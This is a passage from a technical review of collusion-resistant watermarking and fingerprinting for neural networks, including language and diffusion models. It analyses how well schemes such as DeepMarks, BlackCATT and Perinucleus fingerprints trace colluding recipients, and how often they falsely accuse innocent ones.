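The 2019 version repeated the main test with 1,000 coalitions of each size and added a direct attack on the CIFAR-10 network. Three recipients averaged their marked layers and put the result into one member's copy. The merged network was 92.14 per cent accurate, so collusion did not reduce performance, and DeepMarks identified all three recipients. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave the recipients ordinary watermarks that were not designed to resist collusion. They picked at random among the groups that fitted the merged watermark, and the colluder detection rate was only 3.84 per cent.

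The DeepMarks paper also reports tests in which recipients wrote a new codeword over the old one. When they overwrote the layer that carried the original marks, about 6 per cent of those marks were misread in the digit classifier and 1 per cent in the CIFAR-10 classifier. The models' accuracy hardly changed. When colluders did this before averaging their copies, detection of small coalitions dropped significantly. Recipients who find the right layer can therefore cause reading errors, although the paper calls the system provably secure against collusion.

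An earlier simulation by Trappe and colleagues shows why the threshold matters when readings are noisy. They used a 16-point design with 20 recipients, averaged the marked signals of three random colluders, and repeated this 2,000 times at each noise level. They compared thresholds at 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the expected reading for a 1. Higher thresholds caught more colluders but also put more innocent recipients under suspicion. DeepMarks set its threshold at 0.85, near the top of that range, without tuning it.

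### The 2026 retest

Karim and colleagues compared their own system, ZK-Trace, with others, including a DeepMarks-style system. They sampled coalitions of two, three, five and eight from ten recipients and averaged each coalition's model copies. The DeepMarks-style system accused at least one innocent recipient in 50 per cent of the coalitions, and in 58 per cent of those no larger than its code was designed for. ZK-Trace accused no innocent recipients in the same test.

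This is consistent with the theorem behind the code, which assumes that the distributor reads every mark correctly. Karim and colleagues say that bit errors from federated averaging violate this assumption. Their result is the best evidence so far that a block-design code can often accuse innocent recipients when its marks are imperfect.

It is weaker evidence about DeepMarks as originally built. Karim and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and their version stored the marks in the network's scaling parameters instead of its convolutional filters. The marks in the 2019 DeepMarks copies could be read without errors when the copies were distributed, so colluders who only averaged them would not have caused this failure. They would also have had to damage the marks, for example by overwriting them.

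Two colluders can implicate an innocent recipient through a single lost mark in the seven-point code, but they need at least four in the 31-point code. Five colluders may need only one, even in the larger code.

The accusation rule may explain part of the result. Karim and colleagues call it "native Boolean tracing", a term that could describe several rules, including all three in the worked illustration. If the rule had accused everyone whose 0s all appeared, larger coalitions should have implicated more innocent recipients, because they leave more 0s. Instead, the overall rate of 50 per cent means framing was less common above the design size than below it. Some of the difference could come from coalitions of eight leaving only two innocent recipients to accuse, from a lower threshold, or from a rule that accuses nobody when no small group fits. Karim and colleagues plan to release their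 code on publication, which would let others rerun the comparison with a different threshold and a more cautious rule.

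## BlackCATT: recipient codes read from a model's answers

The distributor needs the suspect copy's weights to read a DeepMarks codeword. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023), Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González instead used a model's answers to triggers as the codeword. They knew of no earlier scheme that could trace coalitions this way. Their 2024 paper, *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, adapted the method to federated learning. BlackCATT, which they published with colleagues in February 2026, extended it to larger networks.

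### How labels form a codeword

Every copy learns the same triggers but with different labels, and a copy's labels together form its recipient's codeword. Sharing the triggers reduces the number of queries needed. In an earlier scheme with separate triggers for each recipient, a distributor with 100 recipients would have needed about 600 queries to find a lone leaker, compared with about 18 in the 2023 scheme.

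The block designs in DeepMarks would not work here, because they need averaging to act as a logical AND, and averaging does not affect a network's answers that predictably. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González chose Tardos codes because these work however colluders combine their marks, as long as the marking assumption holds. In *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007) had extended the codes to larger alphabets and found that these could shorten the codewords by up to 80 per cent if colluders can use only their own symbols.

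For each trigger, the distributor secretly draws a probability for every label, rather than the single bias used in the binary code, and assigns recipients' labels at random with those probabilities. To check a suspect model, the distributor submits the triggers one at a time and scores the answers as in the binary code. With ten equally likely labels, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point.

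The distributor accuses a recipient as soon as their total passes a threshold Z, which rises with the number of triggers used. The later federated versions take it from a bound in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*:

Z = L/(3√τ) + √(L²/(9τ) + 2tL), where L = ln(1/ε).

Here t is the number of triggers used so far, τ is the smallest probability that any label can have, and ε is the allowed chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. With BlackCATT's settings for ten labels (τ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶), after 250 triggers the threshold is about 141 and an innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of about 16.

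Stopping early also keeps the unused triggers secret. Whoever runs the stolen model can record each query and later train the model to answer it differently, so the distributor may not be able to reuse a trigger.

### Why merged copies give labels that no colluder holds

The *marking assumption violation rate* is the share of triggers on which a merged model answers with a label that belongs to none of the colluders. For a coalition C and m triggers, it is

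(1/m) × (number of triggers i for which y<sub>i</sub> ∉ X<sub>C,i</sub>),

where y<sub>i</sub> is the merged model's answer and X<sub>C,i</sub> is the set of labels that the colluders hold for that trigger. The rate uses the narrow version of the marking assumption, so a third label counts as a violation even if the colluders' own labels differ.

A small example shows how averaging can produce such a label. Suppose that after ordinary training, A's and B's copies both give "frog" a score of 3 on a certain noise image, through weights that the two copies share. The distributor then marks both copies to answer "ship", and the marking happens to use a different internal unit in each copy. A's copy has a weight of 2 into one unit and a weight of 2 out of it, so "ship" scores 2 × 2 = 4. B's copy does the same through another unit. In the merged copy, each of these weights is the average of 2 and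 0, which is 1. Each unit then adds only 1 × 1 = 1 to the score for "ship", giving 2 in total. "Frog" still scores 3, so the merged copy answers "frog" even though both colluders' copies answer "ship".

A model's answer, unlike a DeepMarks reading, depends on weights from many layers multiplied together, so averaging two copies can weaken a mark that both share. The mark weakens less if the copies store it in similar ways. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that tracing failed altogether if the copies started training from different random weights.

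Their 2023 tests used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 1,000 noise images as triggers. They trained 100 copies, averaged random groups of them, and in some tests altered the averaged model further. The table gives the average violation rates.

| Change after merging | One recipient | Two recipients | Six recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Further training | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
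| Setting 80% of weights to zero | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Even at the highest of these rates, the distributor always identified a colluder, but needed more triggers to do so. Real digits worked less well as triggers than noise, because merged copies tended to give the correct digit instead of the assigned label.

Violations mainly help colluders escape. Each one lowers every colluder's score, because none of them holds the label. Any innocent recipients who hold it gain points and the rest lose points, but an innocent recipient's total score still averages zero if the answer is unrelated to innocent recipients' labels.

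A distributor can tolerate fewer violations when the coalition is larger. The figures below assume that the labels are equally likely and that, when there is no violation, the merged copy gives the label of a randomly chosen colluder. With ten labels and 250 triggers, the average member of a pair still reaches the threshold of 141 at violation rates up to about 51 per cent. For a member of a group of five, the limit is only about 4 per cent. With a hundred labels and BlackCATT's settings for that case, the limit for a group of five rises to about 35 per cent, because a match with a rarer label adds more to the score.

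### The failure in federated learning

In the 2024 version, 100 data owners were the recipients and a trusted server was the distributor. In each round, ten owners computed updates from their own data. The server averaged these updates, added the result to all 100 copies, and then trained each copy on its assigned trigger labels. Owners could leak a copy after any round, so the marks had to work before training finished.

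This simple approach produced copies that gave almost every trigger its assigned label, but it failed against coalitions. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González averaged the two copies in each of 500 random pairs, and the server missed both colluders in 497 cases. It also missed all 500 groups of six. The server identified every lone leaker who left the copy unchanged, but missed 84 per cent of those who trained it further.

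The likely cause is that very few of the network's internal units carried the marks. Updates from other owners kept disturbing the units that mattered for recognising digits, which may have pushed the marks into weaker units that did not survive averaging. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore used *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on only a few. In tests with dropout, the server missed no coalition. Even when six colluders averaged their copies and then removed 80 per cent of the units, the server needed only 97 triggers on average to identify one of them.

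Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2025), in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, looked for the weights responsible. Without dropout, the marking step created weights that varied widely between copies, and further training changed these the most. In most tests, the server needed fewer queries if it shrank the less relevant weights before marking, so that the marks depended on weights the main task also needed. These tests used the same small digit network. When they and their colleagues later tried larger networks for BlackCATT, neither dropout nor this scaling had a significant effect.

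### Training on simulated collusion

BlackCATT includes collusion in the training itself. The server holds every copy, so it can average any two and see how the result answers the triggers. When it marks recipient j's copy, it picks five other recipients and averages j's copy with each of theirs in turn. For each merged copy, it measures how badly the answers fit j's labels and how badly they fit the other recipient's, and keeps the smaller error. The full training loss for the copy is

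L<sub>j</sub> = CE(j's labels, j's copy) + 0.1 × Σ<sub>m</sub> min[CE(j's labels, merged copy), CE(m's labels, merged copy)],

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, and the sum runs over the five other recipients. Taking the smaller error means that the merged copy only has to match one of the two colluders. Training therefore strengthens whichever recipient's labels the merged copy already fits better.

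BlackCATT also changes the triggers during training. After each marking step, the server adjusts the pixels of every trigger to reduce the combined loss over all recipients. Each pixel can end up at most 64 brightness levels from its starting value. Better triggers let the copies give different answers with smaller differences in their weights, so the marking interferes less with the shared updates.

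ResNet18, one of the two networks, needed a further step because it uses *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network according to their typical size and spread. The same scaling does not suit copies whose weights have drifted apart, and updates that help one copy can damage another. The server therefore also penalises each ResNet18 copy when its outputs on ordinary pictures differ from those of the average of all copies. The server used 500 unlabelled paintings for this, so it needed no data from the owners' task. VGG16, the other network, has no batch normalisation and did not need this step.

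### How often coalitions escaped

The main experiments had 20 data owners, ten of whom took part in each round, and 250 triggers that started as random noise. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred categories. For each coalition size, they usually tested 100 random coalitions, averaging the copies within each, and allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent recipient.

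With plain marking, the violation rate for pairs stayed high throughout training. The server could identify a lone leaker about as well as it could with BlackCATT, but it failed against coalitions. With BlackCATT, violations became less common as training went on. By the end, the server caught at least one member of every pair on both networks. It caught every group of five on CIFAR-100, but missed 54 per cent of such groups on CIFAR-10.

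The difference between the two tasks fits the estimate above, in which a 4 per cent violation rate was enough to protect the average member of a group of five when there were only ten labels. BlackCATT also simulates merges of only two copies at a time, so the training does not directly prepare the network for a group of five.

Colluders can leak copies from an earlier round, when the marks were weaker. The server may not know which round a leaked copy came from, and its latest triggers may not suit that copy. The table shows the share of coalitions that the server missed when it used triggers from the round of the leak and when it used triggers from the end of training.

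| Network and round of leak | Accuracy | Same-round triggers: pairs missed | Same-round triggers: fives missed | Final triggers: pairs missed | Final triggers: fives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, round 250 | 86.5% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, round 500 | 87.5% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, round 250 | 68.9% | 8% | 82% | 72% | 100% |
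| ResNet18, round 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two colluders with VGG16 copies could escape by giving up about one percentage point of accuracy if the server used only its final triggers. Keeping older triggers helps, but even with the right version of the triggers, the server would miss most pairs at round 250. Adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once strengthened the marks sooner. For ResNet18 copies leaked at round 250, this cut the share of pairs missed with the final triggers from 72 to 43 per cent, while the highest accuracy fell from 70.5 to 69.5 per cent.

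BlackCATT mostly withstood a second way of merging, in which colluders take each layer from a randomly chosen member's copy. It was less reliable when colluders pruned the merged copy, by setting its smallest weights to zero, and then retrained it on their combined data. Detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that colluding would still be risky, because colluders cannot measure their chance of being caught.

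BlackCATT describes the competing system in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning* as inherently vulnerable to collusion, because it stores each recipient's marks in weights separate from those used for the main task. BlackCATT's experiments do not include that system.

### When the triggers depend on innocent recipients' labels

The bound on false accusations requires the suspect model's answer to be independent of an innocent recipient's label, once the secret probabilities are fixed. BlackCATT can break this condition when it adjusts the triggers. The server assigns the labels first and then changes each trigger image to reduce the loss for all recipients, including those who never collude. If six of the 20 recipients have the label "ship" for some trigger, making the image look slightly more like a ship may reduce the total loss. If colluders later damage the marks, their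 network may answer "ship" because of the image's features. That answer would count against innocent recipients with the label "ship", even though the colluders knew nothing about their codewords.

As an extreme case, suppose ten labels are equally likely and a merged copy has lost all its marks. For each of the 250 triggers, it gives the most common label among the 20 recipients. On average, more than four recipients share that label, so an innocent recipient matches the answer about 22 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. This raises their expected total from 0 to about 98. With a threshold of 141, the distributor would accuse about one innocent recipient in forty, although the formula is meant to limit this to one in a million.

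Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report in a footnote that they did encounter false accusations with a different value of κ, which controls how uneven the secret probabilities are. At κ = 100, each of ten labels has a probability close to 10 per cent, while at κ = 0.5 some labels are much more likely than others. The 2023 and 2024 papers had favoured 100 because averaging copies seemed to act like a majority vote, which can be detected with fewer triggers at that setting. In BlackCATT, κ = 100 led to non-negligible false accusations against specific recipients, particularly with VGG16 when colluders had pruned a merged copy heavily enough and then retrained it. The pruning removed most of the marks, and the retraining then restored the network's ordinary tendencies.

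The footnote gives no count of these accusations. It offers two possible reasons, including that values of κ above 0.5 can make false positives more likely in any Tardos code. For this it cites Simone and Škorić (2011). *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* studies colluders who choose symbols to keep their scores low. With ten equally likely labels, for example, eleven colluders can pick a label that only one of them holds. That person gains 3 points and the other ten lose a third of a point each, so the coalition's combined score falls. Simone and Škorić set the threshold at the average colluder's score, so a lower score also brings the threshold closer to the innocent recipients' totals.

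BlackCATT sets its threshold from the allowed error rate, and colluders cannot lower it, so such an attack should make the system miss colluders rather than accuse innocent recipients. The other reason in the footnote, that adjusting the triggers may weaken their independence from the labels, explains the result better. It may also explain why κ = 0.5 is safer. With uneven probabilities, the most common label at a trigger is usually one to which the distributor gave a high probability, and matching a likely label earns few points. A label with a probability of 60 per cent earns about 0.8 points, compared with 3 for one at 10 per cent.

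### What the false-accusation tests measured

With κ = 0.5 and the one-in-a-million limit, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues recorded no false accusations in any experiment, including those with pruning and retraining. But a few hundred merged copies per experiment are too few to confirm such a low rate. The researchers therefore repeated the accusation tests with the limit raised to 1 in 10, which lowers the threshold enough for errors to appear. The table shows how often the server accused an innocent recipient after a real leak.

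| Number of recipients | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

BlackCATT also reports a test on 250 ResNet18 models trained separately without any marks, using the triggers and codebook from a system with 60 recipients. The server wrongly accused somebody for 21 of these models (8.4 per cent).

All these rates are below 10 per cent. The limit in a Tardos code applies to each innocent recipient separately (Simone and Škorić, 2011, *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*), so with dozens of recipients it would have allowed many more errors. The results therefore support the view of Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues that independence, though not exact, is a reasonable approximation for the numbers of recipients they tested.

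They are weaker evidence for the one-in-a-million limit, because a small dependence has a much larger effect on very rare errors than on common ones. If innocent recipients' totals followed a bell curve, raising a recipient's average by one standard deviation would make a 1-in-10 error about four times as likely, but a one-in-a-million error nearly ninety times as likely. The description of the relaxed test also doesn't mention pruning or retraining the merged copies, the conditions that produced the false accusations with κ = 100.

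The BlackCATT experiments did not test deliberate framing, in which colluders train a copy to give a chosen victim's labels. A single recipient could attempt this after learning some of the triggers, for example by recording the distributor's queries to a suspect service. If the victim also runs a public service, the framer could submit those triggers to it and learn the victim's labels without seeing the weights. The framer could then train their own copy to give the same answers. The marking assumption does not prevent this, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the network on a known trigger. The distributor's best defence is to confirm each accusation with triggers it has never used.

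## Overlapping sets of secret prompts in language models

In BlackCATT, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues gave every copy the same triggers with different labels. The distributor of a language model can put a trigger in some copies and leave it out of others, because a copy without the trigger gives its ordinary answer. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* builds recipient codes this way, and its collusion test involves 2,048 marked copies.

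### Teaching a copy its secret responses

Each mark is a secret prompt paired with a response that the original model is unlikely to give. The distributor trains the copy until it reliably gives that response to the prompt.

The secret response should be unlikely but still plausible. Unmarked models will also give a response that is too likely, while training a model to give a nonsensical one changes its weights more and may harm it. The paper's method for choosing the response is called *Perinucleus sampling*. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The distributor ranks these tokens, skips the most likely ones, which might together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks at random from the few that come next. If a prompt asks for a pet that suits a small flat and the model would normally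 say "cat" or "fish", the secret response might begin with "snail".

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports adding 24,576 such pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, without making it less useful. That is about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes could add. The pairs also survived further training on standard data.

A distributor needs many pairs partly because testing uses them up, as it does BlackCATT's triggers. The paper treats every tested pair as public.

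### Random subsets of a common pool

The distributor creates a pool of M pairs and includes each pair in each copy independently with probability p. A recipient's codeword is therefore a string of M bits, with a 1 for every pair in their copy.

The colluders in this scheme do not merge their weights. They run their copies side by side, send each incoming prompt to all of them and compare the answers. Since the copies behave almost identically on ordinary prompts, a disagreement suggests that the prompt is secret. The paper tests three ways of responding:

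- Majority voting gives the most common answer.
- Minority voting gives the least common answer.
- Non-unanimous refusal declines to answer unless all the copies agree.

This resembles the classical setting more closely than averaging does, because the colluders can decide separately what to do about each disputed mark. The paper also tests merged weights, but only from merges with models that carry no secret pairs, so the results do not show what happens when two recipients average their copies.

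### The definition and the proof

To trace a copy, the distributor gives each recipient one point for each secret prompt in that recipient's copy that the suspect service answers with the paired secret response. The distributor then names the recipient with the most points, with no minimum score required. The paper's definition of collusion resistance requires the named recipient to belong to the coalition with high probability.

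The proof assumes that when all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the colluders give it too. This is the marking assumption applied to answers. Under it, a pool whose size grows in proportion to

2<sup>K</sup> K<sup>K+1</sup> log(N/δ)

is enough to identify one of at most K colluders among N recipients, with a chance of failure of at most δ.

Suppose the service gives the secret response for F pairs. Each of these pairs is in at least one colluder's subset, so the colluders' scores add up to at least F and the highest is at least F/K. The distributor drew the outsiders' subsets independently, so an outsider holds each of the F pairs with probability p. The proof sets p = 1/(2K), which makes an outsider's expected score F/(2K), half the minimum for the top colluder. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that an outsider scores at least twice the expected value falls exponentially as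 F/K grows.

The last step is to make F large enough. The colluders have to answer the pairs that all of them hold, which number M/(2K)<sup>K</sup> on average. The pool must therefore grow quickly with the size of the coalition, but only slightly with the number of recipients.

The number of pairs that fit in one copy therefore limits the size of the coalitions that the method can handle. If each copy holds 24,576 pairs and p = 1/(2K), four colluders have about 48 pairs in common, five have two or three, and six usually have none. A group of six that refused to answer whenever its copies disagreed would leave almost no evidence.

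### The test with three colluders

In the main test, three of the 2,048 recipients colluded and p was 0.243. The distributor identified a colluder almost every time under all three attacks when the pool held more than about 2,048 pairs.

The proof would have set p at 1/6 for three colluders. With the higher value, all three hold about one pair in 70 instead of one in 216, which leaves more answers they cannot suppress. The drawback is a narrower margin between an outsider, who scores 0.243F points on average, and the top colluder, who scores at least 0.333F.

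The scores in the table are averages calculated from the paper's settings for a pool of 2,048 pairs and do not appear in the paper itself. The calculation assumes that the distributor tests the whole pool and that copies without a pair all give the same ordinary answer.

| Attack | Secret responses given | Each colluder's score | Each outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 304 | 212 | 74 |
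| Minority voting | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Non-unanimous refusal | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Refusal leaves the fewest responses to count, but an innocent recipient would have to hold all 29 remaining pairs to tie with the colluders, which is extremely unlikely. If the pool had only 512 pairs, about seven would remain, and at least one innocent recipient would tie for the highest score in roughly three cases in ten.

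With a pool of 2,048 pairs, each copy contains only about 500, far fewer than Llama-3.1-8B held without damage. At p = 0.243, 24,576 pairs per copy would allow a pool of about 100,000. If each investigation used up 2,048 pairs, the distributor could carry out nearly fifty investigations.

### Does the proof protect innocent recipients?

Under the proof's assumptions, δ limits false accusations as well as missed coalitions. The distributor always names exactly one recipient, so failing to name a colluder means naming an innocent person. The proof therefore bounds the chance that any recipient outside the coalition ties with or beats the top colluder.

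This protection depends on comparing scores, because an outsider's score can look incriminating on its own. The chance that none of three colluders holds a given pair is 0.757³, or about 43 per cent, so their copies together contain on average about 57 per cent of any outsider's pairs. An outsider has about 498 pairs in a pool of 2,048, and the colluders can give the secret response to about 282 of them. If the colluders gave every secret response they could, each outsider would score about 282 and each colluder about 498. The distributor would name a colluder by comparing scores, but a simpler rule that accused anyone with more than half of their pairs answered would accuse almost all the innocent recipients.

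The colluders lack the other 216 or so pairs, so they can't reproduce an outsider's whole codeword, and the outsider is safe by Boneh and Shaw's exact-match standard. But under the paper's rule, a framer only needs to make the victim score highest.

### Four or five colluders can implicate an innocent recipient by accident

The guarantee holds only for up to K colluders, and exceeding that limit is dangerous because there is no minimum score. Suppose the distributor keeps p = 0.243 and four recipients collude. When exactly one copy disagrees with the others, the colluders give that copy's answer, and when the copies split two against two, they refuse to answer. They can do this without knowing which answer is the secret one.

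With 2,048 pairs, each colluder would score about 223 on average and each outsider about 212. But with more than 2,000 outsiders, the highest outsider score would be around 255, while the highest colluder score would be only about 238. The distributor would therefore usually accuse an innocent recipient.

With five colluders, even a typical outsider scores higher than they do. If the colluders give the minority answer only when one copy disagrees with the other four, and refuse to answer on closer splits, each colluder scores about 165 and each outsider about 199. Most of the secret responses then come from a single copy, so each colluder gets only about a fifth of the points, while an outsider holds 24.3 per cent of the pairs.

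A minimum score that rises with the number of secret responses would prevent most of these accusations, much as the threshold does in a Tardos code. In the example with four colluders, a threshold of about 274 would let the colluders escape but keep the chance of accusing anyone innocent to around 1 in 1,000. Three colluders who used minority voting would still score well above the corresponding threshold of about 278.

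### Framing a recipient who runs a public service

The proof also assumes that the colluders' answers do not depend on the outsiders' subsets. As with BlackCATT, colluders could break this assumption if their victim offers the model to the public. They can send the victim's service any prompt on which their copies disagree and repeat its answer, while still giving the shared answer whenever their copies agree, as the assumption about unanimous answers requires.

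With three colluders and the same pool, the victim would score about 282 and each colluder about 143, so the distributor would almost certainly name the victim. Fresh prompts would not help, because the colluders recognise each one by the disagreement it causes when it arrives.

If the colluders copied the victim's answers to about one disputed prompt in seven and gave ordinary answers to the rest, the victim would score as high as the average colluder.

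With about 304 secret responses, a threshold of around 111 would be high enough to rule out chance. All four recipients would exceed it, so it would not clear the victim, but a distributor who investigated all four would have the colluders among the suspects. Under the paper's rule, the distributor instead names only the recipient with the highest score. None of the paper's three attacks tests this kind of targeted framing.

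### Suppressing the marks

A leaker may prefer to hide the secret responses. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent schemes for marking or recognising language models. They found that a determined host could make most of the schemes fail completely while keeping the model useful. The attack on one of them, the Perinucleus method, succeeded every time.

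These attacks let a single host evade detection, but not frame another recipient. They still undermine the collusion proof, because a host who can suppress a response in one copy can also suppress responses that several copies share.

A leaker who hides only some of the secret responses can still endanger innocent recipients. Suppose a lone leaker in a system with 2,048 recipients and p = 0.243 hides all but five of the secret responses in the leaked copy. On average, one or two innocent recipients will also hold all five of those pairs and tie with the leaker. A distributor who names the top scorer and breaks ties at random could easily accuse one of them.

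### Language-model codes in 2026

Some work on marking language models for individual recipients does not consider coalitions. *EmbTracker* (2026) marks each participant's copy in federated learning and aims to keep the marks from colliding. Its threat model covers leaks, further training, pruning and altered weights, but not recipients who combine copies.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, do test their system, PPMoE, against coalitions. PPMoE watermarks models that contain many small networks, called *experts*, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A secret trigger makes the router choose a particular expert, and that choice encodes one symbol of the recipient's codeword.

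The distributor trains one small addition to the weights for each symbol at each position. With four symbols and sixteen positions, that makes 64 additions. To make a recipient's copy, the distributor adds the sixteen that spell out the recipient's codeword, which takes seconds and requires no further training.

Averaging then works much as it does in DeepMarks, but leaves more information. If two of five colluders have the same symbol at a position, the averaged weights contain 40 per cent of that symbol's addition. A distributor with the weights can estimate these shares and look for a coalition that fits them. The table shows the largest coalitions for which PPMoE succeeded in every trial.

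| Code | Goal | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 symbols, 16 positions | Name every colluder | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 symbols, 16 positions | Name at least one | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 symbols, 12 positions | Name every colluder | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 16 symbols, 12 positions | Name at least one | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The most striking result, for a coalition of 100, came from a test that could not reveal framing, because all 100 recipients were guilty and any accusation would have been correct. The results for 10,000 recipients are more informative, but they apply only when the distributor can read the weights, since Liu and colleagues did not test tracing coalitions from the model's answers alone.

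PPMoE accuses nobody when the evidence is ambiguous, which is necessary because different coalitions can produce identical weights. Suppose four recipients have the two-symbol codewords 00, 11, 01 and 10. Averaging the first two copies gives equal shares of 0 and 1 at both positions, and so does averaging the other two, so the distributor can't tell which pair made the copy. Such coincidences become rarer with longer codewords and more common with more recipients. The published results include the number of correct identifications but not the rate of false accusations.

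Equal averaging is also a weak test of framing. Since each copy is the original model plus a sum of additions, the recipients with 00, 11 and 01 can add the weights of the first two copies and subtract those of the third to get exactly the copy issued to the recipient with 10. The distributor would find an unambiguous match and have no reason to abstain.

Three recipients can do this to a fourth only if their codewords meet this condition at every position, which is unlikely for any particular group when there are sixteen positions. A larger group has more possible combinations. With four symbols and sixteen positions, 49 recipients with sufficiently varied codewords could combine their weights to make any copy the distributor could issue. To choose the right combination, they would need to know their own codewords and the victim's.

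## Diffusion-model copies built to fail when averaged

The systems described so far try to identify recipients who have merged their copies. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, instead try to make the merged copy useless. They work with text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a compressed picture matching a written prompt. A network called the decoder then expands this picture into the full image.

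Each recipient's codeword has 48 bits, and every image from that recipient's copy contains it. A separate network reads the bits from an image, which is all the distributor needs. To make a new copy, the distributor converts the codeword into settings for a small module in the decoder, without further training. In tests on unaltered copies, the network read 99.6 per cent of bits correctly. The distributor suspects any recipient whose codeword matches at least 41 of the 48 bits read from the image, and names the one whose codeword matches best.

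### What averaging does to the marks

Fei and colleagues first averaged pairs of copies marked by four earlier systems. The merged copies still made good images, but their marks matched each colluder's codeword in only 71 to 77 per cent of positions. At a threshold that wrongly links an image to one recipient in 10,000, the distributor could confirm a colluder 41 to 53 per cent of the time.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues had already explained this pattern. When they averaged two copies, the marks the colluders shared survived, and the others came out at random. *AquaLoRA* (2024) reports the same for another system. Averaging therefore obeyed the marking assumption, although neither system was designed for it. Two random codewords agree in about half their positions, so each colluder's codeword matches the one read from the averaged copy in that half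 and in about half of the rest, or about 75 per cent of positions.

For larger groups, the results are close to what a majority vote among the colluders would give. The first column of percentages is calculated for random codewords, with ties broken at random. Fei and colleagues measured the others.

| Colluders | Match expected from a majority vote | Three earlier systems | System of Fei and colleagues |
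|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 72–76% | 77% |
| 5 | 69% | 67–69% | 71% |
| 10 | 62% | 61–64% | 62% |
| 20 | 59% | 56–58% | 59% |

Averaging has not wiped out the evidence, then. It has mixed the colluders' codewords in a way that tracing codes are designed to handle.

### Were innocent recipients accused?

Fei and colleagues warn that a merged copy may be "erroneously attributed to non-participating parties". They did not measure how often this happens, because their collusion tests compare the marks only with the colluders' codewords.

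We estimate that, with random codewords and two colluders among 10,000 recipients, the chance of any innocent recipient reaching the 41-mark threshold by accident is about 0.3 per cent. But the threshold would also let both colluders escape in nearly nine cases out of ten. If the distributor instead accused whoever matched best, about a third of the accusations would be wrong, because the closest innocent recipient typically matches 37 marks and the closer colluder about 38.

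Deliberate framing may not require merging copies. Fernandez and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtains the network that reads the marks could add another recipient's marks to ordinary images. The attacker would need only one image from the victim's copy to learn which marks to add.

### A different arrangement of weights for each recipient

The module that carries the codeword has 128 internal units. It mixes its inputs into these units, multiplies each unit by one number and adds another, then mixes the results into its outputs:

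output = W<sub>2</sub>(γ · W<sub>1</sub>x + β).

Here x is the input, W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are the mixing weights, and γ and β are the lists of numbers that depend on the codeword. Before issuing a copy, the distributor applies what Fei and colleagues call an *anti-collusion transformation*. It puts the units in a different order for each recipient, rescales their weights and flips some of their signs. Suppose that, for one unit, the distributor multiplies the incoming weights by a<sub>1</sub>, the outgoing weights by a<sub>2</sub>, γ by a<sub>3</sub> and β by a<sub>4</sub>. The output stays the same as long as

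a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> = 1 and a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>4</sub> = 1.

A module with two units shows why averaging then fails. To keep it simple, set γ to 1 and β to 0.

| Copy | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3x − x = 2x |
| Units swapped | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −x + 3x = 2x |
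| Average of the two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both copies double their input, but the average gives 0 for every input. Flipping signs has a similar effect. If the distributor changes the first unit's weights from 3 and 1 to −3 and −1, their product is still 3. Averaging this copy with the original cancels the first unit, so the output is −x.

### How badly the merged copies failed

The main test used Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator. Fei and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better, and the unmarked model scored about 23. Averaging two copies gave a score of 23.6 without the transformation and 79.5 with it.

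Adding more colluders did not help. Another measure, PSNR, expresses in decibels how closely two images match. Merged copies from three earlier systems scored about 30 decibels or more against the unmarked model. With the transformation, merged copies scored 12.6 decibels with three colluders, 11.8 with five, 11.4 with ten and 11.0 with twenty.

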